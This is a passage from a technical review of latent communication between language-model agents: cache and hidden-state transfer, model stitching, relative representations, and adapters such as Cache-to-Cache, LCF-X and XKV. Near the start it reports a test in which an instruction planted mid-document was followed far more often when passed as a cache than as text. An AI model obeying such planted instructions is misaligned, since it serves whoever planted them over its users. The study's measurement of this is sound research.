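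Tests in the same paper raise doubt about the approximation that receiving a cache is nearly the same as receiving the text behind it. On 351 questions about long documents, Qwen3-8B answered 61.3% correctly with a cache and 51.6% with text. When the experimenters planted an extra instruction in the middle of the document, the receiver followed it in 73.3% of cases with a cache and 15.6% with text. These results should have been close if the approximation held, so either it is poor for long documents or the two conditions differed in more than the channel.

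### Replacing the receiver's state or adding to it

Ramesh and Li got their best results by overwriting the receiver's state, whereas LatentMAS leaves the receiver's cache intact and adds to it. Liu treats what a method sends and how the receiver takes it in as conceptually separate choices, though not fully independent in practice. Deng, Liu and Zhu found in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) that the two choices depend closely on each other.

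In a test by Deng and colleagues, the sender reads a passage that contains the answer to a question, and the receiver reads the same passage with the answer blanked out. Both are copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The receiver answered 18% of the questions correctly without a useful message and 66.5% when it was given the full passage. When it could attend to the sender's cache alongside its own, it scored 55.5% with no training and 69.5% after the researchers trained small additions to its attention layers. The test had 200 questions, which is too few to reliably distinguish 69.5% from 66.5%.

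Deng and colleagues replaced each key in the receiver's cache with the most similar one from a bank of 6,000 keys that the same model had produced from other texts. The receiver then answered nothing correctly, even though the replacements closely resembled the originals (an average cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 means the same direction).

Hidden states showed the opposite pattern. Of the questions it could answer from the full passage, the receiver got 74.2% right when the sender's states replaced its own at the blank, and at most 43.8% when the states of three senders were blended in.

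Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to where each kind of state enters the computation. Attention divides weight among tokens based on their keys, so a small error in a key can shift weight to the wrong token. A hidden state passes through normalisation and addition, which keep small errors small. The evidence is limited to one small model family, and the software gave the receiver the exact positions in the passage at which to insert the hidden states. Agents in ordinary use would have to find those positions themselves.

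### Size and information

The kinds of state differ enormously in size. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and 36 layers. Each layer stores keys and values for 8 attention heads (the parallel comparisons within a layer), with 128 numbers per head. If every number takes 16 bits, one position in a text requires:

| What is sent | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
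| Token | log₂ 151,936 | about 17 bits |
| Averaged embedding or hidden state | 4,096 × 16 bits | about 8 kB |
| KV cache | 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 16 bits | about 147 kB |

A maintenance log of 2,000 tokens would take up about 4 kB as token numbers and 295 MB as a cache. Agents on the same processor may be able to share the cache without copying it. Over a network with a speed of one gigabit per second, the transfer alone would take about 2.4 seconds. Liu states the general condition for a latent message to save time:

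t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject

S is the size of the message and B is the bandwidth. The other terms are the writing and reading time the message saves, and the time needed to set up the transfer, convert the state and insert it.

These sizes are upper limits on the information in a message. For a given model, the log determines the cache, so the cache can't contain more information about the pump than the log does, which is 4 kB at most. The same applies to the latent thoughts in LatentMAS, because the model computes them from its input without random sampling. A cache can still give the receiver far more information than "The pump failed on Tuesday", since it covers the whole log, and the receiver doesn't have to read the log itself. Sending the log as text would convey the same facts in far less data.

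Counting bits also assumes that every distinguishable number has a distinguishable effect. By that count, a hidden state of Qwen3-8B could hold as much information as 3,800 tokens. Zou and colleagues estimate 377 tokens by assuming that models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Counting bits gives the same result if each of the state's 4,096 numbers can take only three values. The two estimates differ tenfold only because they assume different levels of usable precision, and neither measures what a receiver extracts.

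Experiments with shortened messages come closer to such a measurement. When Du and colleagues cut Interlat's messages to half their length, the receiver's success rate rose from 70.5% to 72.1% on seen tasks and fell from 65.4% to 61.2% on unseen tasks.

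## Why separately trained models can share a representation

The agents in LatentMAS all run on the same model. A factory might instead buy its log reader from one company and its claims agent from another. The claims agent would then receive numbers from a model with a different training history, and possibly with hidden states of a different length.

### The same distinctions on different axes

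Training starts from random weights, and chance affects which position in a hidden state encodes what. Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to dates and one that responds to machine parts. If an engineer swaps the units, along with the weights the next layer applies to them, the network's outputs stay the same. A second network trained on the same data could end up with the swapped order, or with two units that each respond to a mixture of dates and parts. Both networks would distinguish Monday from Tuesday equally well, but a vector from one would mean something different in the other.

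Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, gives the example of two image classifiers with similar accuracy, one of which represents a Persian cat with 512 numbers and the other with 2,048. Representations can be just as incompatible when they are the same size. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, fed the output of one image classifier's early layers directly into the later layers of another, and the combined network misclassified more than 99% of the images.

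The statement that two models "share a representation" can mean at least three things:

- **Similar geometry.** Items that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other, perhaps at similar distances or angles.
- **A learnable map.** A simple function, fitted on examples, converts one model's states into states that the other can process.
- **Usable messages.** The receiver does its own task better because of what a converted state tells it.

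Most of the research concerns geometry and maps, and a latent channel between agents needs usable messages.

### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi repaired their combined network by training one small layer between the two halves, a technique now known as model stitching. For two networks A and B, the stitched network computes

F(x) = B_{>j}( T( A_{≤i}(x) ) )

where A_{≤i} is the first i layers of A, B_{>j} is everything in B after layer j, and T is the stitching layer. Both halves stay frozen, and training adjusts only T. T is usually an affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant.

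The receiving half in their experiment came from AlexNet, an early deep image classifier with an error rate of 43% on its own. The lower layers came from three other networks. One was trained on ImageNet, the photo collection also used to train AlexNet. Another was trained on Places, a collection of scene photos, and the third on a mixture of the two. The table gives the error rates after stitching.

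| Layers that the other network supplied | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on both | Trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| First two | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| First three | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| First four | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| First five | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The early layers are almost interchangeable. Later layers are more specialised, and the network trained only on scenes fits least well there, although its 65% error is still far better than chance.

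In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) measured the stitching penalty, which is the error of the stitched network minus the error of the intact network B. A powerful enough T could learn the task by itself, so they kept T simple and also tested stitching in the lower layers of an untrained network. The penalty for the untrained network was high, especially at later layers, which indicates that T was not learning most of the task by itself.

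The penalty was small for trained networks. It was at most 3 percentage points for networks that differed only in their random starting point, and at most 5 when lower layers from a network that had learned its features from unlabelled images replaced those of a conventionally trained network. Some replacements improved the network, as when one trained on 10,000 images received lower layers from one trained on 25,000. Bansal and colleagues tested only image models and left language for future work.

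Stitching and measures of geometry can give different results for the same pair of networks. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of geometry, compares the pattern of similarities among items in one model with the pattern in the other and gives a score between 0 and 1. Bansal and colleagues compared a network trained with labels to one trained without them and found CKA scores between 0.35 and 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. They explain that such a gap can arise because, for example, appending 1,000 random numbers to every vector lowers the CKA score, but a stitching layer can discard those numbers.

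Errors in the other direction are a bigger problem for anyone who treats a successful stitch as proof of a shared representation. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compared two ways of finding T. Task loss matching trains T so that the stitched network gives correct answers. Direct matching doesn't use the answers and instead makes T(A_{≤i}(x)) as close as possible to B_{≤j}(x), the state B produces for the same image.

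Balogh and Jelasity then ran a very easy test, which a method passes if it rates each layer of a network as more similar to itself than to any other layer in that network. Direct matching and the standard measures of geometry passed in every case. Task loss matching identified the right layer only 64% of the time in one type of image classifier (ResNet-18) and 24% of the time in another (a small vision transformer). They attribute this to T producing states that happen to lead the receiving half to the right answers but are unlike any it normally receives.

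A stitch trained on a task therefore shows that the sending layers contain the information the task requires and that a simple function can convert it into a form the receiving layers can use correctly, but not that the two networks organise that information in the same way. Interlat's adapter, which learns partly from the receiver's errors on household tasks, could likewise succeed even if the sender's states don't closely resemble the receiver's.

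### Relative representations

A different approach avoids the trained layer by changing how each model describes an item. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, choose a set of shared items, called anchors, and describe everything else by its similarity to them. If e(x) is a model's vector for item x and a₁ to a_m are the anchors, then

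r(x) = ( cos(e(x), e(a₁)), cos(e(x), e(a₂)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_m)) )

where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Both models must process the same anchors, but their vectors can have different lengths, because r(x) always contains m numbers. The method assumes that retraining a network changes its axes and leaves the angles between its vectors alone.

A two-dimensional example shows when this works. In the table, model B's vectors are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, model C's are model A's with the first coordinate doubled, and model D's are model A's shifted by (1, 0).

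| Model | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Item | Relative representation of the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B, rotated | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| C, stretched | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| D, shifted | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.89, 0.95) |

For model B, the cosines are 0 × (−0.8) + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 and (−1) × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, the same as for model A, although the item's coordinates are different. For model C, the item's length is √(1.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.44, so the cosines are 1.2/1.44 ≈ 0.83 and 0.8/1.44 ≈ 0.55. The item is closer to anchor 2 in model A but closer to anchor 1 in model C, so a reader that had learned from model A would misread it.

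Although model C's geometry differs from model A's, it has lost no information. Halving the first coordinate of every vector turns model C back into model A, and a stitching layer could learn to do that from a few examples. A stitching layer can also easily undo shifts like the one in model D. Moschella and colleagues acknowledge that shifts change cosines, but point out that networks commonly centre their vectors during processing.

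The first test used two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different data. Across about 20,000 words, the average cosine between a word's FastText vector and its Word2Vec vector was 0.01, so the raw coordinates were unrelated. After conversion with 300 randomly chosen anchors, the average rose to 0.86.

Moschella and colleagues then trained a classifier on one model's vectors and connected it to another model without further training. In one experiment, the classifier learned to predict from English product reviews whether the rating was good or bad. They then gave it vectors for Spanish, French and Japanese reviews, produced by a separate language model for each language. The anchors were either English reviews paired with their machine translations or matching sentences from Wikipedia. The scores are F1, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of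 100.

| Language of the reviews | Ordinary vectors | Relative, translated reviews as anchors | Relative, Wikipedia sentences as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

With ordinary vectors, the classifier did about as well on the three new languages as guessing, which scores about 50. Relative representations restored most of the performance above that level for Spanish and less than half of it for Japanese.

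Finer distinctions transferred less well. One classifier sorted images into 20 broad categories and scored 91.9 with the encoder (the network that turns images into vectors) it had trained on. With three other encoders, it scored between 76.8 and 84.3. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the corresponding score fell from 78.9 to between 30.8 and 48.3. This is a concern for communication between agents, because a message like "The pump failed on Tuesday" is useful only if it preserves fine distinctions.

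"Zero-shot" in the paper's title means that the connection needs no training of its own, but the classifiers were trained on relative representations from the start. An existing language model takes vectors in its own coordinates, so it could not use a list of 300 cosines as input. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) therefore also covers methods that translate directly from one model's space into another's. Moschella uses "latent communication" for any reuse of representations across networks, whether or not agents exchange messages.

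*From Bricks to Bridges* (Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) soon challenged the assumption that retraining preserves the angles between a network's vectors. It compared networks using the cosine and three measures of distance, each of which ignores a different set of distortions. The measure that showed the closest match varied with the architecture and the dataset, even among networks that differed only in their random initialization, and it also varied among seven pretrained text models. If retraining only rotated and rescaled the vectors, the cosine should have shown the closest match every time. Cannistraci and colleagues therefore computed several relative representations with different measures and combined them, which improved zero-shot stitching. Their method still assumes that the networks share some structure, but it doesn't require knowing in advance which distortions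 separate them.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photo of a pump and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same object, and models trained separately on enough images or text will learn similar representations of the things those data describe.

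Huh and colleagues give two reasons to expect separately trained models to share a representation. Each additional task a model must perform rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer remain for a model that performs many tasks. Larger models can also express more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation if there is one.

Their main measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each item i, they find the k items closest to it in model A and the k closest in model B, and calculate what share of these neighbours the two lists have in common:

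m(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k, summed over all n items i

If four of a maintenance log's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other, that log contributes 0.4. The measure needs no map between the models, and it can compare a language model with an image model if each caption has a matching picture.

Huh and colleagues used this measure to compare 78 image models with different architectures, training data and objectives. The models that did well on a wide range of tasks closely resembled each other, while the weaker ones varied more. Using captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they also found that the better a language model predicts text, the more its neighbourhoods agree with those of capable image models, even though neither kind of model needed training on the other's data. Agreement was higher still for CLIP, a family of image models trained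 with captions, but fell after those models were trained further to classify images.

One important limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that models receiving different information may never reach identical representations. For example, touch can reveal the shape of an object but not its colour.

The most damaging technical criticism concerns how researchers measure convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity scores rise with the size of the models even when the representations have nothing to do with each other. They identify two causes:

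- **Width.** For independent random vectors with d_A and d_B numbers and n test items, the squared covariance between the two sets, added up over all pairs of coordinates, averages d_A · d_B / (n − 1) instead of zero. Scores such as CKA inherit this effect, so wider models appear more alike. The neighbour measure is much less vulnerable because its chance level is k / (n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. With 1,001 items and 10 neighbours, that comes to 1%.
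- **Depth.** Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs and two 36-layer models offer 1,296, so deeper models have more opportunities for a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the items so that model A's vector for one item is paired with model B's vector for another, which destroys any real correspondence. They recalculate the score over many shuffles and use the results to set a threshold. A real score counts only to the extent that it exceeds this threshold. When the reported score is the best match over all layers, they repeat the whole search over layers for each shuffle.

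After this correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared. Agreement between image and language models on which items are neighbours remained significant, but agreement on the distances to those neighbours did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

Huh and colleagues can answer part of this criticism from their original paper, because their main evidence used a nearest-neighbour measure, and results from measures of that kind held up. Gröger and colleagues describe their own result as a refinement of the earlier findings. But the stronger idea that models increasingly agree on distances has lost much of its support. The criticism also affects attempts to derive a map between models from their similar geometry. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*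 (2025) proves that the error after stitching has an upper limit that depends on kernel alignment, a measure of overall geometry related to CKA. This guarantee is less useful if part of the measured alignment comes from the width of the models. Agreement about neighbours is too weak to replace kernel alignment, because many irregular distortions that no simple map can undo still leave neighbours in place.

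Philosophers have objected to the "reality" part of the Platonic representation hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across modalities but finds the Platonic explanation unmotivated. It argues that the underlying reality is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This objection seems only partly fair, since Huh and colleagues write of convergence towards a representation of the probabilities of events in the world and discuss what form that representation might take.

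*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a different difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs with both pumps and compressors, correlation cannot show whether it represents pumps, compressors, or anything that is either one. Two models could therefore show matching statistics without representing the same thing. For a latent channel, testing what the receiver does with the state matters more than settling what the state represents, but the problem does mean that a high similarity score is not enough to infer that the models understand each other.

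### Translation without paired examples

Stitching and relative representations need items that both models have processed. In principle, the shape of the two representations alone could be enough to match them. Someone with two maps of the same coastline, neither with place names, can turn one until its outline fits the other and then see which towns correspond. This fails if the coastline is too regular, because several positions then fit equally well.

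Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, achieved something similar for text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that software can compare passages by meaning. Their system, vec2vec, learns from vectors of both models without being told which vectors belong to the same text. Each model gets its own adapter, A₁ or A₂, and a shared network T follows. After training, the two models' vectors for a document d nearly coincide in a common space:

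T(A₁(M₁(d))) ≈ T(A₂(M₂(d)))

Here M₁ and M₂ are the embedding models. Further steps then turn vectors from the common space into vectors of the target model.

To test the translations, Jha and colleagues compared each one with the target model's real vectors for a batch of 8,192 texts. For translations into the space of a model called GTR, the results were:

| Method | Average cosine with the correct vector | Correct vector is the nearest | Average rank of the correct vector |
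|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| Optimal transport, an older matching method | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |

Random guessing would give an average rank of about 4,097. The older method practically never found the right text, while vec2vec almost always did, despite the similar cosines of 0.70 and 0.80. Vectors from one embedding model can all point in roughly the same direction, so a translation can be close to the correct vector but even closer to thousands of wrong ones. An average cosine is therefore poor evidence that a translated message keeps the original's meaning.

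The training and test texts in this comparison came from the same dataset, Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia passages. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same goal with linear transformations. If such simple maps are enough, the spaces of these embedding models must be quite similar in shape. But an embedding model is trained only to place texts with similar meanings near each other. It doesn't generate text, and no receiver in these experiments had to act on a translated vector. An agent's hidden states during a task also reflect its instructions, its position in the text and the word it is about to write.

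### Features and steering between language models

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) comes closer to agents because it works with the hidden states of models that generate text. The method fits an affine map between a layer of one language model and a layer of another:

h_B ≈ P · h_A + b

A researcher can use P to transfer tools that took effort to build for model A, such as probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden states to change what the model writes.

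Translating a steering vector from model A to model B requires only the matrix P. If v = h₁ − h₂ is the difference between two states of model A, the corresponding difference in model B is (P · h₁ + b) − (P · h₂ + b) = P · v, because the constant b cancels out.

The paper reports transferring probes between two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million weights, and testing them on eight classification datasets. The steering experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models. Vectors that make the model with 2 billion weights answer in a language other than English were converted for the model with 9 billion. The converted vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between.

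This split is a useful negative result because a single map converted every vector, and its average accuracy would have hidden which languages it worked poorly for. The models in each pair also belong to the same family, which should make conversion easier than between models from competing companies.

The linear map that Ramesh and Li added between two Llama models also had uneven effects, improving performance on law questions and reducing it on psychology questions. Their test sets were small, but both results are consistent with a map that preserves some kinds of content and damages others.

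### From a map to a message

A stitched network has an easier task than a receiving agent. Its upper layers receive a representation of the input they have to classify, and nothing else. The claims agent already has its own instructions and a half-finished form in its context. It has to combine these with a state computed from a log it has never processed, and use that state for a question that the sender's model was not necessarily answering.

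The content that matters may also be only a tiny part of the state. In both companies' models, a log entry about a pump that failed on Monday probably has an entry about a pump that failed on Tuesday among its nearest neighbours. Even if every entry had the same neighbours in both models, a map between them could still change Monday to Tuesday and put the wrong date on the warranty claim. Such an error would barely affect a similarity score averaged over thousands of texts.

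A high similarity score can mean little, even within a single model. Deng and colleagues found that a receiver could not answer any question when given substitute keys that closely resembled the originals. Whether a translated state from a different model works better depends on how the receiver's layers process it, so anyone building a channel between working language models has to test the receiver's answers as well as the fit of the map.

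## Latent links between different language models

Suppose the factory's log reader runs on Qwen3-8B and its claims agent on gpt-oss-120b. Both models have 36 layers, but little else about their internals matches. Their vocabularies and hidden states differ in size, and the log reader stores twice as many numbers per token in its KV cache as the claims agent does. An engineer who wants to pass the log reader's cache to the claims agent has to allow for six kinds of difference:

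| Difference | Problem | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | The fortieth position in one cache may cover different letters from the fortieth in the other | Pair tokens by the text they cover |
| Number of layers | Some layers have no obvious partner | Pair layers from the top down or by relative depth, or learn the pairing |
| Width | The vectors have different lengths | Train a network to convert them |
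| Attention heads | The caches divide keys and values among different numbers of heads | Join all the heads into one vector, or use some heads twice |
| Position encoding | Each model rotates its keys by its own angles | Undo the sender's rotation and apply the receiver's |
| Context | If the models have read different texts, their tokens have no partners | Send a summary without positions, or add the sender's cache as a separate memory |

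Models with matching cache formats can still fail to use each other's caches, because each model learned its own coordinates in training. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, tested this with pairs of Qwen3 models whose caches have the same shape. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% with its own cache and 83.5% with Qwen3-8B's. When Qwen3-8B received Qwen3-4B's cache, its score fell from 91.2% to 39.2%. Between the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, a swap in either direction reduced the receiver's score to chance level.

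Blending the two caches worked better than swapping them. Khare's method, CacheFuse, needs no training and computes

fused cache = θ · sender's cache + (1 − θ) · receiver's cache

With θ at 0.6, Qwen3-4B scored 91.7%, slightly more than Qwen3-8B scored alone. The best θ differed between pairs, and Khare chose it using the test results. Choosing it on separate practice questions still gave 91.2%. Blending scored higher than a written hint on all four benchmarks in three of the four pairings, but the written hint scored higher on all four in the pairing where Qwen3-4B sent to Qwen3-8B.

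### Cache-to-Cache

Most pairs of models have caches of different shapes and need a trained adapter. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, built one that adds a correction to the receiver's cache at each layer n:

C′_n = C_n + F_n(C_n, S_m)

Here C_n is the receiver's own cache at that layer, S_m is the sender's cache at the layer paired with it, and F_n is the part of the adapter that serves layer n. The procedure has seven steps:

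1. Both models read the same input, and each computes its own cache.
2. The software pairs the tokens. It turns each of the receiver's tokens back into letters and runs the sender's tokenizer on them. If this produces several tokens, it picks the one that covers the most letters.
3. It pairs the layers from the top, the last with the last and the second-to-last with the second-to-last, until the shallower model runs out.
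4. For each token, it joins the two models' keys end to end, and a small network projects them to the receiver's size and mixes them. A second network does the same for the values.
5. Another part of the adapter scales the resulting correction separately for each attention head, depending on the input.
6. A gate at each layer lets the correction through or blocks it. During training the gate can be partly open, so that gradients pass through it, but in use it is either open or closed.
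7. The receiver writes its answer from the corrected cache.

Training adjusts only the adapter, not the two language models, to help the receiver better predict the answers in 500,000 general instruction examples. After this training, 98% of the gates stayed open, compared with about half when Fu and colleagues trained the adapter on exam questions alone.

Keeping the receiver's own cache was essential. The receiver averaged 20.7% across four multiple-choice benchmarks when the projected cache replaced its own, 44.9% when the software added the correction to the receiver's cache, and 48.0% when the software also used the gates.

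The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. On ARC-Challenge it scored 41.0% alone, in 0.28 to 0.29 seconds per question. With three different senders, the results were:

| Sender | Sender alone | Written message | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.1% | 49.5%, 1.00 s | 54.5%, 0.36 s |
| Llama3.2-1B | 33.6% | 50.0%, 0.70 s | 53.4%, 0.47 s |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.5% | 53.9%, 6.56 s | 55.4%, 0.40 s |

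Qwen3-4B-Base scores so low on its own because it was not trained to follow instructions and often fails to use the required answer format. Its cache was still useful to the receiver. Across all four benchmarks, Cache-to-Cache scored 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than written messages, depending on the sender.

The written messages were at a disadvantage, however, because Fu and colleagues told the sender to describe the most essential background knowledge in one clear sentence and not to give the answer. The cache had no such restriction, so it could convey the answer if the sender had already worked it out while reading the question. With Qwen3-4B as the sender and a more elaborate adapter, the small receiver scored 81.0% on ARC-Challenge, close to the 87.5% that the sender scored alone.

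Fu and colleagues also measured how much of the gain depends on having a second model:

| Set-up | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B alone | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuned, without a sender | 41.5% |
| Cache-to-Cache with a copy of itself as sender | 46.4% |
| Cache-to-Cache with Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender | 48.0% |

About 9.5 of the 11 points came from running the method with a copy of the receiver, which has no information the receiver lacks. Using a different model as the sender added the remaining 1.5 points. An independent test has since examined more closely whether the receiver uses the sender's content.

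Cache-to-Cache pairs tokens one by one, so both models must read the same input. The sender can add its own interpretation of a text, but it cannot pass on a text that the receiver has not read. At the factory, the claims agent would have to read the entire maintenance log before it could use the log reader's cache.

### Smaller adapters and separate contexts

The Cache-to-Cache adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B is nearly as large as either model, with 478 million weights that take up 956 MB. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) reduced it to 19 million weights and 39 MB. Their adapter processes keys and values together instead of in two separate networks, and compresses the 2,304 numbers per token and layer to 128 before expanding them again. Keeping the adapter in only nine of the receiver's 28 layers shrank it further, to 13 MB.

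On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the receiver averaged 23.6% alone, 29.1% with Cache-to-Cache, 31.9% with the 39 MB adapter and 31.3% with the 13 MB one. The comparison somewhat favours the small adapters, because Rossi and colleagues stopped training theirs after 300 steps, near peak performance, but used a Cache-to-Cache adapter from the end of its 1,929 training steps. According to Fu and colleagues, that adapter scored 44.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Redux after 300 steps and 42.9% at the end.

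The smaller adapter saves memory but little training time, because most of the work in each training step is running the two frozen language models. A step took 52 seconds instead of 66 on the same type of GPU.

Rossi and colleagues also built LCF-X, a version for models that have read different texts. For each passage the sender has read, an attention step condenses the cache into one key and one value per head. A second step condenses these summaries into one per layer. The adapter then combines this summary with the receiver's cache at every position, so it no longer needs pairs of matching tokens.

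The test used questions from HotpotQA that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The sender read five paragraphs and the receiver read another five, and each set contained one of the two needed paragraphs. Both agents were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, so this experiment tested separate contexts but not different models.

| What the receiver gets | Exactly correct | Time to first word |
|---|---|---|
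| Its own five paragraphs | 14.5% | 14 ms |
| All ten paragraphs | 16.8% | 18 ms |
| Its own five and a written message of up to 200 tokens | 20.5% | 410 ms |
| Its own five and LCF-X | 25.3% | 48 ms |

The paper's headline gain of 23% over text is relative and amounts to 4.8 percentage points. LCF-X also beat a receiver that had all the evidence, so the transfer of missing facts can't fully explain its advantage. The adapter was trained on about 70,000 HotpotQA questions, so it may also have made the receiver better at answering this kind of question. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two effects.

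LCF-X has other limits. It condenses the sender's cache without regard to what the receiver already knows, and it expects both models to have the same number of layers and the same arrangement of heads. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, address both with a method called XKV:

1. Attention condenses each model's cache into one to three summaries per layer and head.
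2. A learned matrix converts the sender's layers to the receiver's number of layers.
3. A small network merges the summaries of both models into one memory vector per receiver layer, and attention exchanges information among these vectors.
4. Each position in the receiver's cache searches this memory and receives its own correction.

No step pairs one model's tokens with the other's, so the two models can have different tokenizers. The corrections start at zero, so an untrained adapter leaves the receiver's behaviour unchanged.

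The experiments covered all nine ordered pairings of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model on five datasets in which each agent had part of the evidence. XKV averaged 52.4 points, an extended version of LCF-X 49.8 and written messages 48.9. XKV was 6.8 times as fast as text. With a Qwen sender and a Llama receiver, XKV scored 62.7 and text 56.3, but with a Qwen sender and a Gemma receiver, both scored 43.0. On QASC, a science dataset, the Gemma receiver scored 65.8% with text and 55.1% with XKV.

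The sender's model family made almost no difference. A Qwen receiver averaged 51.2 with a Qwen sender and 51.3 with a Gemma sender. This could mean that XKV converted both families' caches equally well, or that little of the sender's evidence got through and the receiver benefited mostly from the adapter's training.

### Rebuilding the receiver's cache

The corrections in these methods only have to improve the receiver's answers. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train their adapter to produce the cache that the receiver would have computed if it had read the sender's text. They call this dense alignment because it covers every receiver layer and head instead of a summary.

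One reason for this choice was an experiment on erasing parts of the message between two copies of Qwen3-4B. When the receiver could see the question, it solved 88.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K with only 10 of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values, and 91.7% with all of them. When it had only the cache, its accuracy stayed low with as many as 150 groups and reached 83.4% with 250. A receiver that lacks the input therefore seems to need most of the cache.

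The adapter undoes the rotation of the sender's keys and pairs layers by relative depth. A separate small network then converts the keys of each head, and another converts the values, before the software applies the receiver's rotation. Training has two phases. In the first, which lasts 30,000 steps, both models read the same text, and the loss is the squared difference between the converted cache and the receiver's own, summed over all layers l and heads g:

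L = Σ ( ‖K̃ − K‖² + ‖Ṽ − V‖² )

K and V are the receiver's own keys and values, and K̃ and Ṽ are the converted ones. In the second phase, which lasts 2,000 steps, the receiver learns through the adapter to produce worked solutions to maths and science questions. It receives the question in half of the examples and only the converted cache in the other half.

Chen and colleagues tested six pairings of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. For Qwen3-8B as sender and Qwen3-4B as receiver, the accuracies were:

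| What the receiver gets | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 82.4% | 44.2% | 65.0% |
| Question and written message | 89.4% | 63.2% | 79.4% |
| Question and Cache-to-Cache | 72.5% | 37.4% | 70.2% |
| Question and dense alignment | 91.8% | 83.4% | 77.9% |
| Written message only | 28.0% | 69.4% | 25.2% |
| Dense alignment only | 91.4% | 81.6% | 77.1% |

The last row matters most for private evidence. Even when the receiver couldn't see the question, it answered nearly as well, so the converted cache must have conveyed most of the question's content. The weak results for text in the same condition are less informative. On MMLU-Redux the receiver was guessing, presumably because the sender's message left out the answer options, and an ordinary system would forward the question.

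Training probably explains much of the large gain on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The second training phase used problems of the same kind, and even a weaker sender raised the score. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.2% to 82.0% with Qwen3-4B as the sender, though Qwen3-4B scores 44.2% alone. On MMLU-Redux, which the training did not cover, written messages beat dense alignment in all six pairings.

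The method also worked between models from different companies. When Mistral-7B was the sender, Qwen3-4B scored 90.4% on GSM8K with this method and 72.3% with written messages. When Qwen3-4B was not given the question, dense alignment still scored higher than text on the three benchmarks related to its training, but lower on the other three.

In another test, two agents each read one of the two documents needed to answer a HotpotQA question, before seeing the question. A third agent then received the question, some irrelevant documents and the other agents' converted caches. With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen3-4B as the receiver, the third agent gave exactly the right answer in 56.0% of 7,241 cases, compared with 23.8% when the two agents forwarded their complete documents as text and 35.9% when it received all the documents directly. The two text conditions contained the same evidence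 but differed by 12 points, so the prompt's layout evidently mattered a lot. The cache condition also had the advantage of an adapter trained on 20,042 examples of this task.

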